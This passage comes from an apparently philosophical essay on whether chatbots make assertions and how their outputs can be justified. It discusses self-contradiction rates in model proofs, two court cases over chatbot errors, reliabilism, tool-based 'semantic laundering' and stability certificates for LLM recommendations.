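*r* is the share of a model's proofs that conflict with at least one of its separate judgements, and γ, which they set to 5, controls how much small amounts of conflict lower the index. The index ranges from 0, when every proof conflicts with a judgement, to 1, when none does.

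| Model | Self-contradicted proofs, out of 300 | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 54% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 160 | 53% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 122 | 41% | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 114 | 38% | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 82 | 27% | 0.52 |
| o3 | 79 | 26% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61 | 20% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58 | 19% | 0.62 |

Because of the logarithm, the index is not a probability, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou treat it as one when they say that a GPT-5.2 proof has a nearly 40% chance of conflicting with the model's own judgements. The figure from their counts is 19%. Similarly, only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 contradicted themselves in more than half of their proofs, although five models score below 0.5. The counts could still be too low, since a model might also reject some of its valid steps if asked about them.

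Even 19% is a lot for errors that the models themselves rate as elementary. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that a human beginner who makes such errors usually makes them everywhere, because he doesn't know better. The models, however, give the right answer when the question comes up alone, so a second pass over each step may catch the error.

The measure compares outputs with other outputs, so it needs no claim about beliefs. But it covers only part of discursive responsibility. Arkoudas and Batzoglou asked whether a step was valid, which is different from challenging a model to defend or withdraw its own proof. Consistency also doesn't settle who is accountable for an error. If a chatbot gave a customer the same wrong date however she asked, she would still want to know who was to blame.

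### Can anyone sanction a chatbot?

Butlin and Viebahn argue in *AI assertion* that anything capable of assertion must meet two requirements. Its outputs must have descriptive functions, meaning roughly that they are supposed to represent how things are. The agents it interacts with must also be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn base the second requirement on the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms.

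Butlin and Viebahn argue that a model fresh from pretraining fails the descriptive function requirement. This is plausible, because pretraining rewards a good continuation of a fairy tale as much as one of a shipping notice. Fine-tuning for "correctness", or for "groundedness" (roughly, sticking to reliable sources), may give a model's outputs a descriptive function. But they hold that fine-tuned models still can't be sanctioned and so can't make assertions.

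One reply is that developers routinely sanction models, since false answers become rarer when developers penalise them in training. Human sanctions have much the same effect. Marsili says that reputational damage matters because it motivates speakers not to make false claims. If a sanction is any response to falsehood that makes falsehood rarer, then retraining is a sanction.

Although only the developer can retrain a chatbot, a customer can sanction some chatbots indirectly by pressing a thumbs-down button, much as she can sanction a rude clerk by writing to his manager. Complaining to the chatbot itself is less effective. It may change what the chatbot says for the rest of the conversation, but it doesn't alter the weights, so the next customer may well be told "Thursday" too.

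The more serious objection is that retraining may be no loss to the chatbot, whereas a clerk minds losing his reputation. Correcting a slow clock makes it more accurate, but nobody thinks the correction is a punishment. A clock's display also has a descriptive function, so if correction were enough for a sanction, a clock would meet both requirements for assertion.

We could exclude the clock by requiring that a sanction be unwelcome to whoever receives it. But then the chatbot needs something like desires before it can assert anything, and the account is no longer neutral about mental states. Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion is therefore plausible if sanctions have to matter to their target, but anyone who accepts it for that reason must ask what the chatbot cares about instead of what it believes.

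### Speaking on someone else's behalf

If the chatbot can't answer for the claim "Thursday", perhaps the retailer can. In a proxy assertion, one person or group, the principal, asserts something through someone else. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* gives the example of Kevin Lewis, a spokesman for Barack Obama, who read out a statement in 2017 denying that Obama had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. Lewis spoke the words, but they counted as Obama's assertion. Similarly, if you give someone power of attorney to sell your house, her signing counts as you closing the sale.

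According to Ludwig, a proxy can speak for a principal only if the principal has authorised it to, the audience understands the general arrangement, and the audience knows that this proxy has the authority. A retailer's chatbot seems to qualify, because the retailer put it on the website to answer customers, and customers know this.

But Ludwig's proxy has to exercise her own agency to do the job, so if the chatbot isn't an agent, it can't be a proxy in his sense. His account does leave room for a looser version, because he also discusses objects that have a function only because people collectively accept that they do, such as a rook in chess or a $20 bill. People could accept a chatbot's outputs as the company's word much as they accept printed paper as money.

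It is harder to say whether the retailer authorised the particular claim. Lewis had a prepared statement. When the chatbot copies a date from the carrier's record, the retailer has more or less approved the answer in advance. But if the chatbot has no record and produces "Thursday" anyway, nobody has approved or even foreseen that answer.

The retailer might still have authorised the claim in a general way. Ludwig notes that spokespeople may have permission to answer questions in their own words, and a company can hardly disown every answer it didn't write. That seems a fair basis for attributing "Thursday" to the retailer, since the chatbot was there to answer that kind of question. It would be much less fair if the chatbot called a rival shop's owner a thief, because permission to talk about parcels doesn't extend that far.

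General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are worse candidates because it is unclear who the principal would be. People ask them about almost anything, the developer has no view on most of the topics, and the user is usually the audience.

The retailer can be the one who should answer for a claim without having asserted it, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for the dog's bite. Courts can decide who pays without deciding what counts as an assertion, and they did so in two well-known cases.

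### What the courts asked

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt read in an answer from the chatbot on Air Canada's website that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduced fare and didn't get it.

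The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading representation, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The tribunal found for Moffatt on each point:

- **The company's care:** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate.
- **The reader:** It was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. Customers have no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't, and Air Canada didn't explain why they should have to double-check.
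- **Disclaimers:** Air Canada referred to terms in its tariff but never produced them, so it had no contractual defence.

Air Canada also argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal considered the chatbot just part of the website, and held the airline responsible for all the information there. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

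The ruling did not depend on what the chatbot believed or on whether anyone at the airline had foreseen its answer. An Air Canada representative had already admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The chatbot was due to be corrected, but only the airline had to pay, which is roughly how Butlin and Viebahn would expect sanctions to work.

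The ruling is weaker evidence about language models than its fame suggests. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used, so an employee may have written the answer in advance. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law, which had focused on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a legal mailing list, calls it a low-level decision with only a superficial analysis of the problem.

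In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT, a language model, to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit. After several failed attempts, it produced a summary which falsely said that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in *Walters v. OpenAI*. OpenAI argued early on that ChatGPT's output wasn't a publication, but according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the court refused to dismiss the case at that stage and gave no explanation.

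In May 2025, the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds, which Tedone (2026) sets out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output as stating actual facts about Walters. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, either through negligence or through "actual malice", which in American law means publishing something while knowing it is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. Third, Walters had no damages to recover.

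The warnings mattered for the first ground. In its filing, available through the legal news service Law360, OpenAI pointed to a notice under the text box telling users that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The judge found that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Riehl also knew about the real lawsuit and had seen ChatGPT make mistakes before. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that he found the summary to be false within an hour and a half of further research.

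Human states of mind mattered in this case, but none of the three grounds depended on what ChatGPT believed. Actual malice concerns what the people at OpenAI knew. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) notes that Walters also failed to show that Riehl believed the output.

In its finding about the reasonable reader, the court came close to saying that ChatGPT's output lacked the force of an assertion. On Marsili's account, a speaker who is only guessing can dismiss the question "How do you know?" But if a general warning turned every answer into a guess, ChatGPT's correct summaries would be guesses too, and people ask for summaries to find out what documents say. The court didn't go that far. Tedone points out that it set no general test of a "reasonable AI user" and gave considerable weight to what this particular reader knew. She expects that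 disclaimers may carry less weight as people come to trust AI systems more.

Moffatt and Riehl both received false information from a chatbot, but Moffatt had no reason to doubt it and Riehl had several. That difference explains much of why Air Canada lost and OpenAI won, though the cases also involved different legal claims in different countries.

A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) suggests that if a newspaper prints a chatbot's libel, the victim would have a slim chance against the chatbot's maker and a better one against the newspaper. This fits the commitment accounts well, since a newspaper that prints the accusation as fact has clearly asserted it, whether or not the chatbot did. OpenAI's terms also required users to "take ultimate responsibility" for what they publish. It is harder to say who should answer when a reader acts on the claim without publishing it,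 for example by quietly deciding not to hire the person it accuses.

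## What can justify an output if the system believes nothing?

The customer may want to know whether there was any good reason to say "Thursday", regardless of who has to pay for a wrong delivery date. Most of philosophers' detailed theories of justification are about beliefs. They explain when a person's belief has enough evidence behind it or comes from a good enough source. If the chatbot believes nothing, it has nothing these theories can be applied to.

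An obvious remedy is to take a theory of justified belief and replace "belief" with "output". This works better than one might expect, although some theories lose an essential part.

### Good grounds without a believer

Ingrid, who ignored the evidence about a dangerous neighbourhood and trusted a black cat instead, had good grounds for her belief but didn't hold it on those grounds. Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, set out the usual conditions for doxastic justification, which Ingrid lacked. A person S's belief in *p* is doxastically justified if and only if:

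1. S has sufficient reasons to believe *p* (propositional justification);
2. S believes *p*;
3. S's belief is appropriately connected to those reasons.

We are supposing that the chatbot fails the second condition. The other two can be adapted, with some work.

The first condition mentions a person who has reasons. But in *The Intertwinement of Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Melis (2018) describes propositional justification as roughly a property of propositions, which suggests that we could leave the person out. The carrier's record supports "The package will arrive on Thursday" whether a clerk, a chatbot or nobody reads the record. We can then ask whether the information used to produce an answer supports that answer.

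Some philosophers would object that support depends on who has to use it. *Ideal rationality and the relation between propositional and doxastic justification* (2023) argues that an account of propositional justification should reflect the agent's cognitive capacities. A child who knows the basic rules of arithmetic doesn't thereby have justification to believe every theorem that follows from them. For outputs, we could use the capacities of a competent reader and ask whether the tracking record would support "Thursday" for someone who knows how to read such records. This standard refers to a person's capacities, but it doesn't require the chatbot to believe anything.

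Most epistemologists take the third condition to mean that the belief must be *based on* the reasons. Silva and Oliveira describe two broad views of what this means. On doxastic views, a belief is based on a reason when the person also believes that the reason supports it, so these views can't apply to a system without beliefs. On causal views, roughly, the reason must have caused the belief, and a tracking record can cause an output.

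We can test whether the chatbot's answer depended on the record by changing the date in the record from Thursday to Friday and asking the same question again. If the answer changes to "Friday", it depends on the record. If it stays "Thursday", the record supported the original answer but probably had no part in producing it. This experiment is much harder to do with a clerk, who would remember the first date.

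Depending on good evidence is still not enough for justification. Silva and Oliveira discuss a case by the philosopher John Turri in which two jurors know that a defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim, was seen at the scene by several witnesses and left fingerprints on the weapon. Both jurors conclude from these facts that he is guilty. Miss Proper does so because she sees that the facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely, while Miss Improper thinks they make it overwhelmingly likely because of how she reads some tea leaves. Both base their beliefs on the evidence, but only Miss Proper's belief is justified.

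A chatbot could resemble Miss Improper if it always gave the last date on the tracking page. On this customer's page, the last date happens to be the expected delivery date, so the answer is right and would change if that date changed. On other pages, the last date is when someone last scanned the parcel. We would have to test the chatbot on those pages to discover the fault.

### Popper's unread tables

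Karl Popper wanted to take belief out of the theory of knowledge. In a 1967 lecture, "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject", he distinguished three "worlds": physical things, mental states, and the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. He argued that scientific knowledge belongs to the third world, and that philosophers who study scientists' beliefs are therefore studying the wrong thing.

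Popper asked his audience to imagine two disasters. The first destroys all our machines and tools, and our memory of how to use them, but leaves the libraries and our ability to learn from books. The second destroys the libraries as well. He thought civilisation could recover from the first after much suffering, but would take thousands of years to recover from the second. He argued that this difference shows that the contents of books matter independently of what anyone currently believes.

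He also imagined a computer that prints tables of logarithms. He held that each figure contains objective knowledge, even if nobody ever looks at it. Presumably, so would a delivery date that a program copies from a record into a message nobody reads.

The main objection is that the libraries help only because people can read them. After the first disaster, the survivors recover by learning from books, and learning seems to mean acquiring well-supported beliefs. On this view, an unread table is at most a means to knowledge. Popper replied that, to contain knowledge, a book need only be capable of being understood, even if nobody ever understands it. But a reader would have to do the understanding, so it is doubtful that he has removed the knowing subject completely.

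Even if Popper is right, he doesn't help us much with warrant. Objective knowledge, in his sense, includes false theories, and he thought that we can test and criticise theories but never justify them. We can examine the contents of the claims "it will arrive on Thursday" and "it will arrive on Friday" without asking who believes them. That is useful for functional evaluation, but we still need a way to tell which claim has better support.

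### Reliable processes

Reliabilism offers one answer. In a 1979 paper, Alvin Goldman argued that a belief's justification depends on the process that caused it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) explains, wishful thinking and guesswork often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces a high enough proportion of true beliefs. That proportion must be well above half but need not be 100%.

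We can measure what proportion of a system's outputs are true as easily as we can for beliefs. David Armstrong, who defended a related theory of knowledge, compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature. Nobody thinks a thermometer believes anything, so the comparison suggests that reliability can matter without belief.

Goldman added a principle for beliefs inferred from other beliefs. The inference must be *conditionally* reliable, meaning roughly that it tends to give true conclusions from true premises, and the beliefs it starts from must themselves be justified. Similarly, the dates a chatbot gives are only as reliable as the records it copies them from. If the carrier's scanners often log the wrong parcel, "Thursday" has little warrant, even though the chatbot copied it perfectly.

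Laurence BonJour's best-known objection to reliabilism concerns Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he does or doesn't have it. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief comes from a reliable process, but BonJour thinks Norman isn't justified in holding it.

Suppose that a chatbot without tracking data nearly always gets the delivery date right, and nobody has noticed. Part of what seems wrong with Norman is that he goes along with a belief without asking where it came from. The chatbot doesn't accept or reject anything, so this criticism applies only to people who rely on it without having checked its record. We can therefore say that the output has warrant but that a customer would not yet be justified in trusting it. (How she could become justified is the subject of the next section.)

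The new evil demon problem, another objection to reliabilism, also loses some of its force when the theory is applied to outputs instead of beliefs. In this thought experiment, people have experiences exactly like ours, but a demon makes all of them misleading. Their perception is unreliable, yet many philosophers think their beliefs are as justified as ours because they have the same evidence. Similarly, if fraudsters replaced the carrier's records with convincing fakes, the chatbot would use them just as it used the real ones. We may want to say that a deceived person did the best she could, but there is less reason to be so generous to the chatbot's output, because a customer who asks for a date needs one that is likely to be right.

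Philosophers of science had already applied reliabilism to computers. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, were concerned with computer simulations, whose calculations are too long and complex for a person to check step by step. Their answer, computational reliabilism, is that scientists can trust a simulation's results when the simulation is a reliable process. They discuss four sources of evidence for its reliability:

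- **Verification and validation:** checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results fit the world.
- **Robustness analysis:** checking whether the results survive changes to the model's assumptions.
- **History:** looking at where similar methods have succeeded and failed.
- **Expert knowledge:** drawing on what specialists know about building and using simulations.

In later work, Durán extends the account to a broader range of algorithms and contrasts it with justification through transparency. Transparency justifies an output by showing how the algorithm's internal functions and variables produce it. For the delivery chatbot, that would mean showing how the network's calculations produced "Thursday". A computational reliabilist could instead compare the delivery dates the chatbot gave in the past with the actual ones.

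*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* presents computational reliabilism as a way for people to justify their disposition to believe or disbelieve a system's results. This doesn't require the system itself to have beliefs. Critics worry that computers lack accountability. A good track record may show that a chatbot is reliable, but it doesn't make the chatbot answerable for its mistakes. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, points out that philosophers often take scientific collaboration to depend on trust between agents who can be held accountable, and argues that existing accounts of AI in science don't fit easily with this.

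A track record is also harder to establish for a chatbot than for most simulations. A flood simulation does one kind of job, while a language model may answer a question about a parcel, then one about tax, then write a limerick. Its success at one of these tasks is weak evidence that it will do well at the others.

### One claim, several success rates

Suppose the retailer checks a large sample of its chatbot's answers. The answer "The package will arrive on Thursday" belongs to all three classes below. The figures are invented.

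| Class of answers | Answers checked | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model's answers | 10,000 | 8,700 | 87% |
| Its answers about shipping | 1,000 | 620 | 62% |
| Its answers read from a tracking record | 500 | 480 | 96% |

The 62% is an average over two very different processes. The other 500 shipping answers were produced without a record, and only 140 of them (28%) were right. If an answer needs a success rate of at least 90% to be warranted, then "Thursday" is warranted when classed as an answer read from a record but unwarranted when classed as an answer about shipping, even though it is the same answer, produced in the same way.

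*The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) illustrates the problem with a woman called Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they don't have a success rate. Only a type of process has one, and those events belong to endlessly many types. They are an instance of vision, of judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and, because the window is solid, of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which sounds unreliable. Until reliabilists say which type's success rate counts, their theory doesn't determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

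Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. First, it must be principled, since otherwise we could pick whichever type gives the verdict we already favour. They compare an unprincipled choice to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then deciding what is suitable after seeing which horse won. Second, it must give plausible verdicts. Third, it must explain justification in terms of reliability, without using some other standard to sort the types. They consider solutions based on common sense, science and context, and conclude that the prospects are "worse than bleak".

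We can't solve the problem by always choosing the narrowest type, because every lucky guess would then count as perfectly reliable. The narrowest type that includes the chatbot's answer contains only that answer, so its success rate is 100% if the package comes on Thursday and 0% if it doesn't.

Hans Reichenbach proposed a more promising rule for a similar problem about the probability of single events. He recommended using the narrowest class for which we can compile reliable statistics. For "Thursday", that would normally be the class of answers read from a tracking record. If the parcel was travelling during a postal strike and the retailer had enough data on strikes, the class would narrow to answers read from a tracking record during a strike.

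This rule is easier to apply to chatbots than to people. The retailer can check its logs to see whether the software retrieved a record, whereas nobody keeps a log of how Smith identifies trees. But the rule makes an answer's warrant depend on what statistics somebody has collected. This seems wrong as an account of warrant, because an answer doesn't become better supported when the retailer hires an analyst.

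Conee and Feldman could also ask why we divided the answers by whether they came from a tracking record. Presumably we did so because we already regard tracking records as good evidence. If so, some of the justification that reliabilism attributes to reliability may come from evidence. The class is acceptable in itself, since we can describe it without words such as "evidence" or "justified", but the worry about how we chose it remains.

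For practical purposes, an evaluator can report several success rates and explain what each is for. A retailer deciding whether to keep the chatbot for shipping questions should look at the 62%. A customer should look at the 96% if she can see that her answer came from a tracking record, and at the 28% if she can see that it didn't. Reporting several rates doesn't solve the philosophical problem, because it doesn't settle whether "Thursday" is warranted.

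### True by luck

Even a suitable success rate doesn't fully explain what is wrong with a lucky answer. Suppose the chatbot had no record but said "Thursday", and the package came on Thursday. We want to say that this particular answer could easily have been wrong.

Philosophers call a belief *safe* if it could not easily have been false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the condition as "If S were to believe *p*, *p* would be true", evaluated in situations close to the actual one. An older version of the entry describes this as local reliability, as opposed to a process's global reliability over a wide range of cases. For outputs, the condition becomes "If the system were to output *p*, *p* would be true".

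The lucky "Thursday" fails because the chatbot would still have said "Thursday" if the van had broken down and the package had come on Friday. An answer read from an up-to-date tracking record is safer, because the record would probably have shown the delay and the chatbot would then have given a different date.

The condition should also cover what else the same process might have produced. Otherwise, a chatbot's output "91 is 7 times 13" would count as safe even if the model had picked the numbers at random, because that sentence is true in all circumstances. If the model outputs "7 times 14" every third time we ask, its correct answer was lucky too.

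Some answers look safe because they seem to come from a better process than they do. Many chatbots can call *tools*, which are programs that perform tasks such as searching a database or doing a calculation. The results go into the model's input. Suppose the retailer's chatbot calls a tool labelled "delivery expert", which is only a second language model with no access to the carrier's data. The tool returns "Thursday", and the chatbot tells the customer that, according to the delivery system, her package will arrive on Thursday.

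Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that passing a claim through a tool adds no warrant by itself. They define the warrant of a proposition P as a pair:

$$\text{warrant}(P) = \langle O, I \rangle$$

For a claim P, *O* is the observations behind it, and *I* is the inference rules that lead from those observations to P. A step increases P's warrant only if it adds a new observation or a new validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation. *Semantic laundering* happens when a system treats a weakly supported claim as strongly supported after it has passed through a trusted interface, although no step has added an observation or a validated rule.

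To prevent this, Romanchuk and Bondar propose that software label each tool by what it does. An *observer*, such as a sensor or a database query, reports the state of the world. A *computation* sorts, filters or otherwise transforms existing observations. A *generator*, such as a language model, produces new propositions, which the system should never record as observations. They argue that common software for building AI agents doesn't make these distinctions, so it gives the "delivery expert" the same standing as the carrier's database.

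If the package does arrive on Thursday, the customer has received a true claim with an apparently good source, but the source had no connection with what made the claim true. It is like the thirsty travellers' mirage, which happened to have water nearby. Romanchuk and Bondar say that, unlike in the traditional examples, this is no accident, because the software produces the same effect every time. They are right that the software will promote every one of the tool's claims in the same way, but it is still an accident when one of them is true.

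Romanchuk and Bondar's most ambitious claim is a "Theorem of Inevitable Self-Licensing". The theorem assumes that a system treats its own outputs and its tools' outputs as the same type of proposition, accepts every tool result as an observation, and lets generated propositions affect a claim's standing. One language model can then generate a claim, and a second can raise the claim's standing by endorsing it. Romanchuk and Bondar regard this as circular and conclude that better models cannot fix it. They make the same objection to using one language model to judge another's answers.

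The argument is conceptual, and its stronger conclusion depends heavily on the definitions. Romanchuk and Bondar don't count a language model's generation as a validated rule, however often it is right, but a reliabilist would want to know how often that is. If the second model reliably detected mistakes, such as overlooking a public holiday on Thursday, its approval would add some warrant, much as a second doctor's opinion can support a diagnosis without circularity even though both doctors are offering opinions.

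A second doctor couldn't catch the first one's mistakes if he always repeated them. Language models may well repeat each other's mistakes to some extent, since developers train them on much of the same text. How much a second model adds is therefore partly an empirical question. Labelling a tool a generator is a good reason to ask that question, but it doesn't answer it. Labelling a tool an observer doesn't show that its reports are accurate either, since an observing instrument such as a thermometer can be broken.

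### Testing the process

If a right answer can come from a bad process, checking answers one at a time won't be enough. Quattrociocchi and colleagues make a strong version of this point. They think that evaluating only what a language model produces is a "category error", and that we should evaluate the reliability of the whole pipeline that delivers it. They propose four kinds of test, which we could apply to the delivery chatbot as follows:

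- **Handling uncertainty:** Does it ask for a tracking number when it needs one?
- **Response to causes:** Does its answer change when the parcel's route changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant details do?
- **Unusual conditions:** Does it still do well when familiar patterns break down, such as during a strike?
- **Abstaining:** Does it decline to name a day when it has no basis for one?

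These are all tests of what the system does, so a functional evaluator can use them without deciding whether it has beliefs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think it has none, and infer that its answers can look increasingly reliable without the mechanisms that normally make reliability possible. That inference is weak. If 96% of the answers a chatbot reads from records are right, and that accuracy holds under unusual conditions, the process is reliable whether or not it resembles human judgement.

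"Category error" is also too strong, because a customer can check the answer "Thursday" with the carrier without studying how the chatbot produced it. But she will learn very little from this about whether its next answer will be accurate, and many questions, such as whether to buy a laptop or a tablet, have no comparable source to check.

### A certificate for recommendations

In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) try to assess warrant when nobody can look up the right answer. They borrow from philosophers who connect knowledge with what would happen in nearby situations. On their definition, a recommendation has more warrant if it remains supported across a wider range of reasonable variations in the situation. They deliberately leave "supported" and "reasonable" undefined, much as those philosophers often leave "nearby" undefined.

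Since nobody can observe warrant directly, they estimate it with a *reliance certificate*. The model first chooses between two options. It then faces four sets of tests, and fails a set if its preference reverses even once:

- **T0, repetition:** The model gets exactly the same question ten more times, with some randomness in how it answers.
- **T1, rewording:** The question changes but the decision doesn't. For example, the options swap places, "which is better?" becomes "which is worse?", or a close synonym replaces a word.
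- **T2, narrower situations:** A question about college students might become one about engineering students. There are eight of these.
- **T3, broader or related situations:** The same question might become one about students in general, or about high-school students. There are eight of these too.

The results determine which of four categories the recommendation receives.

| Category | Where the recommendation has support | Test results |
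|---|---|---|
| No Warrant | Not even in the original situation | Fails T0 or T1 |
| Conditional Warrant | In the original situation, but not in every reasonable narrower one | Passes T0 and T1, fails T2 |
| Basic Warrant | In the original and all reasonable narrower situations, but not in every reasonable broader or related one | Passes T0 to T2, fails T3 |
| Strong Warrant | In all of these | Passes everything |

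A low category can be useful. If a model recommends laptops for college students but tablets for art students, the recommendation gets only Conditional Warrant, and the buyer learns to consider the student's subject.

Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family on 100 questions about everyday and professional decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the variations. In a check of 24 variations, most human raters agreed with the intended type for 23. The results varied greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations received No Warrant on 25 questions and Strong Warrant on 36, whereas Llama 3.1 8B's received No Warrant on 81 and Strong Warrant on 15.

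To test whether the categories mean anything, Vardi and Sedoc put the same questions to 63 people, with 20 to 22 answering each one. They measured agreement as the gap between the two options' vote counts divided by the total number of votes, so an even split scores 0 and a unanimous vote scores 1. People tended to agree more on questions where a model's recommendation had a higher category. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models, but only 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, which could easily be chance. Accounting for how long people took to answer barely changed the results, so the categories weren't just picking out easy questions. T1 contributed the most, while T3 added no statistically significant information about human agreement for any model, perhaps because few recommendations got far enough for it to matter.

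The categories also differed from the models' stated confidence. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both stated 100% confidence when asked whether a musician is better off selling 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, but both failed T0 and T1.

### Warrant or only consistency?

Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model, which gives the same answer however the question changes, might get Strong Warrant for every recommendation it makes. They suggest that organisations screen out models whose categories hardly vary, but this could miss a model that is stubborn about only one subject. For example, a model that has learned from advertising to prefer a particular brand of printer may recommend that brand however the question is worded and for every kind of office. It would then receive Strong Warrant for that recommendation while behaving sensibly on everything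 else.

The certificate resembles the safety condition, except that safety requires an answer to be true across nearby cases, while the certificate can check only whether the recommendation stays the same. This limit is understandable, because the method is meant for questions whose answers nobody can verify. But a stable recommendation is valuable only if it was a good one to begin with.

Failing a test is more informative than passing it. If a model's recommendation changes when the options swap places, the order probably had more influence than the merits. Even then, the fault may lie with the model rather than the recommendation. Everyone in the human sample agreed on whether airport or resort-area hotels are usually nicer, but Llama 3.1 8B's recommendation got No Warrant. Vardi and Sedoc define warrant as a property of the recommendation and not of the model, yet a good recommendation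 can get a poor rating because the model is weak.

Human agreement with a consistent output doesn't establish that the output is warranted. People can agree on something false, and a model trained on human writing may be consistent about the same falsehood. People can also disagree because they lack information. The participants split 12 to 10 on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, while both Claude models' recommendations received Strong Warrant. We can measure energy use, so the near-even vote may show only that most participants didn't know the answer.

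The better evidence comes from a smaller test, in which Vardi and Sedoc compared the certificates with expert judgement. They assembled 40 questions in areas such as hiring and sourcing, with ten intended for each category. Experts wrote half of the questions and reviewed the other half, which Vardi and Sedoc wrote. Average certificates rose or stayed level in the expected order for all six models tested, though the trend was not statistically significant for GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the intended category on 24 of the 40 questions, and GPT-4.1 nano on 12. Labelling every question No Warrant would have matched 10.

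The experts had also named the better option for the 30 questions that were meant to have some warrant. Whenever a model's recommendation on one of these questions was rated above No Warrant, it matched the experts' choice. We would not expect this from a model that was merely stubborn, so the result is some evidence that stable recommendations tend to be good.

This evidence is limited because the set is small and clear-cut questions may be easy to answer both well and consistently. A harder test would use decisions whose results become known later, such as whether a parcel will arrive by Thursday, so that researchers could compare each certificate with what happened.

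## Can a reader gain knowledge from a source that believes nothing?

A well-supported delivery date helps the customer only once she reads and believes it. She certainly has beliefs, so we can ask, without adapting any theory, whether this one is knowledge. But many philosophers think a speaker can't pass on knowledge they don't have. On their view, testimony, which is learning something by accepting what a speaker says, works like a line of people passing buckets of water, where nobody can pass on a full bucket if theirs is empty.

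This comparison relies on the principle that a hearer knows *p* from a speaker's testimony only if the speaker knows *p*. If that principle is right and knowledge requires belief, nobody can learn anything by testimony from a chatbot that has no beliefs.

### Pupils who know what their teacher doesn't

The best-known counterexample is Jennifer Lackey's Stella, a creationist schoolteacher who teaches human evolution because the evidence supports it, though she doesn't believe it. She prepares the lesson carefully from reliable books, and her pupils believe it solely on her word. They seem to know what she taught them, but Stella can't know it herself if knowledge requires belief.

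Lackey concludes that whether a listener can learn from a speaker depends on how reliable the speaker's statements are, not on what the speaker believes. On this view, which is close to reliabilism, the customer could learn from a reliable chatbot.

Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, explain why a simpler example wouldn't work against the principle. Rupert has laryngitis, so his eight-year-old son Ian phones the internet provider and repeats instructions he doesn't understand. Rupert follows them and fixes the router. Defenders of the principle can say that Ian works like a voice message machine, so Rupert's real informant is the person at the call centre. They can't say this about Stella, who explains the lesson and endorses it as an expert. A chatbot that copies a date from the carrier's record is in much the same position as Ian.

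Paul Faulkner gives the main reply to Lackey. He agrees that the children know, but says that Stella is passing on what other people know. He therefore weakens the principle to require only that *someone* earlier in the chain knows *p*. Biologists know how humans evolved, so Stella's class is no longer a counterexample.

Even the weaker principle would rule out much of what we seem to learn from computers. Suppose a scanner logs a parcel, the carrier's software estimates that it will arrive on Thursday, and a chatbot passes that estimate to the customer. Perhaps nobody believed that the parcel would arrive on Thursday until the customer read the chatbot's message.

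Carter and Nickel argue against the weaker principle with a case about people. A physicist detects a particle whose existence conflicts with her religion. *Nature* sends her paper to two referees who share her faith, and they repeat the experiment and confirm the result. Stella then teaches it to an older class. None of these people believes the particle exists, but Stella's pupils seem to know that it does. The discovery has to be new, because otherwise Faulkner could say Stella had learned of the particle from somebody who believed in it.

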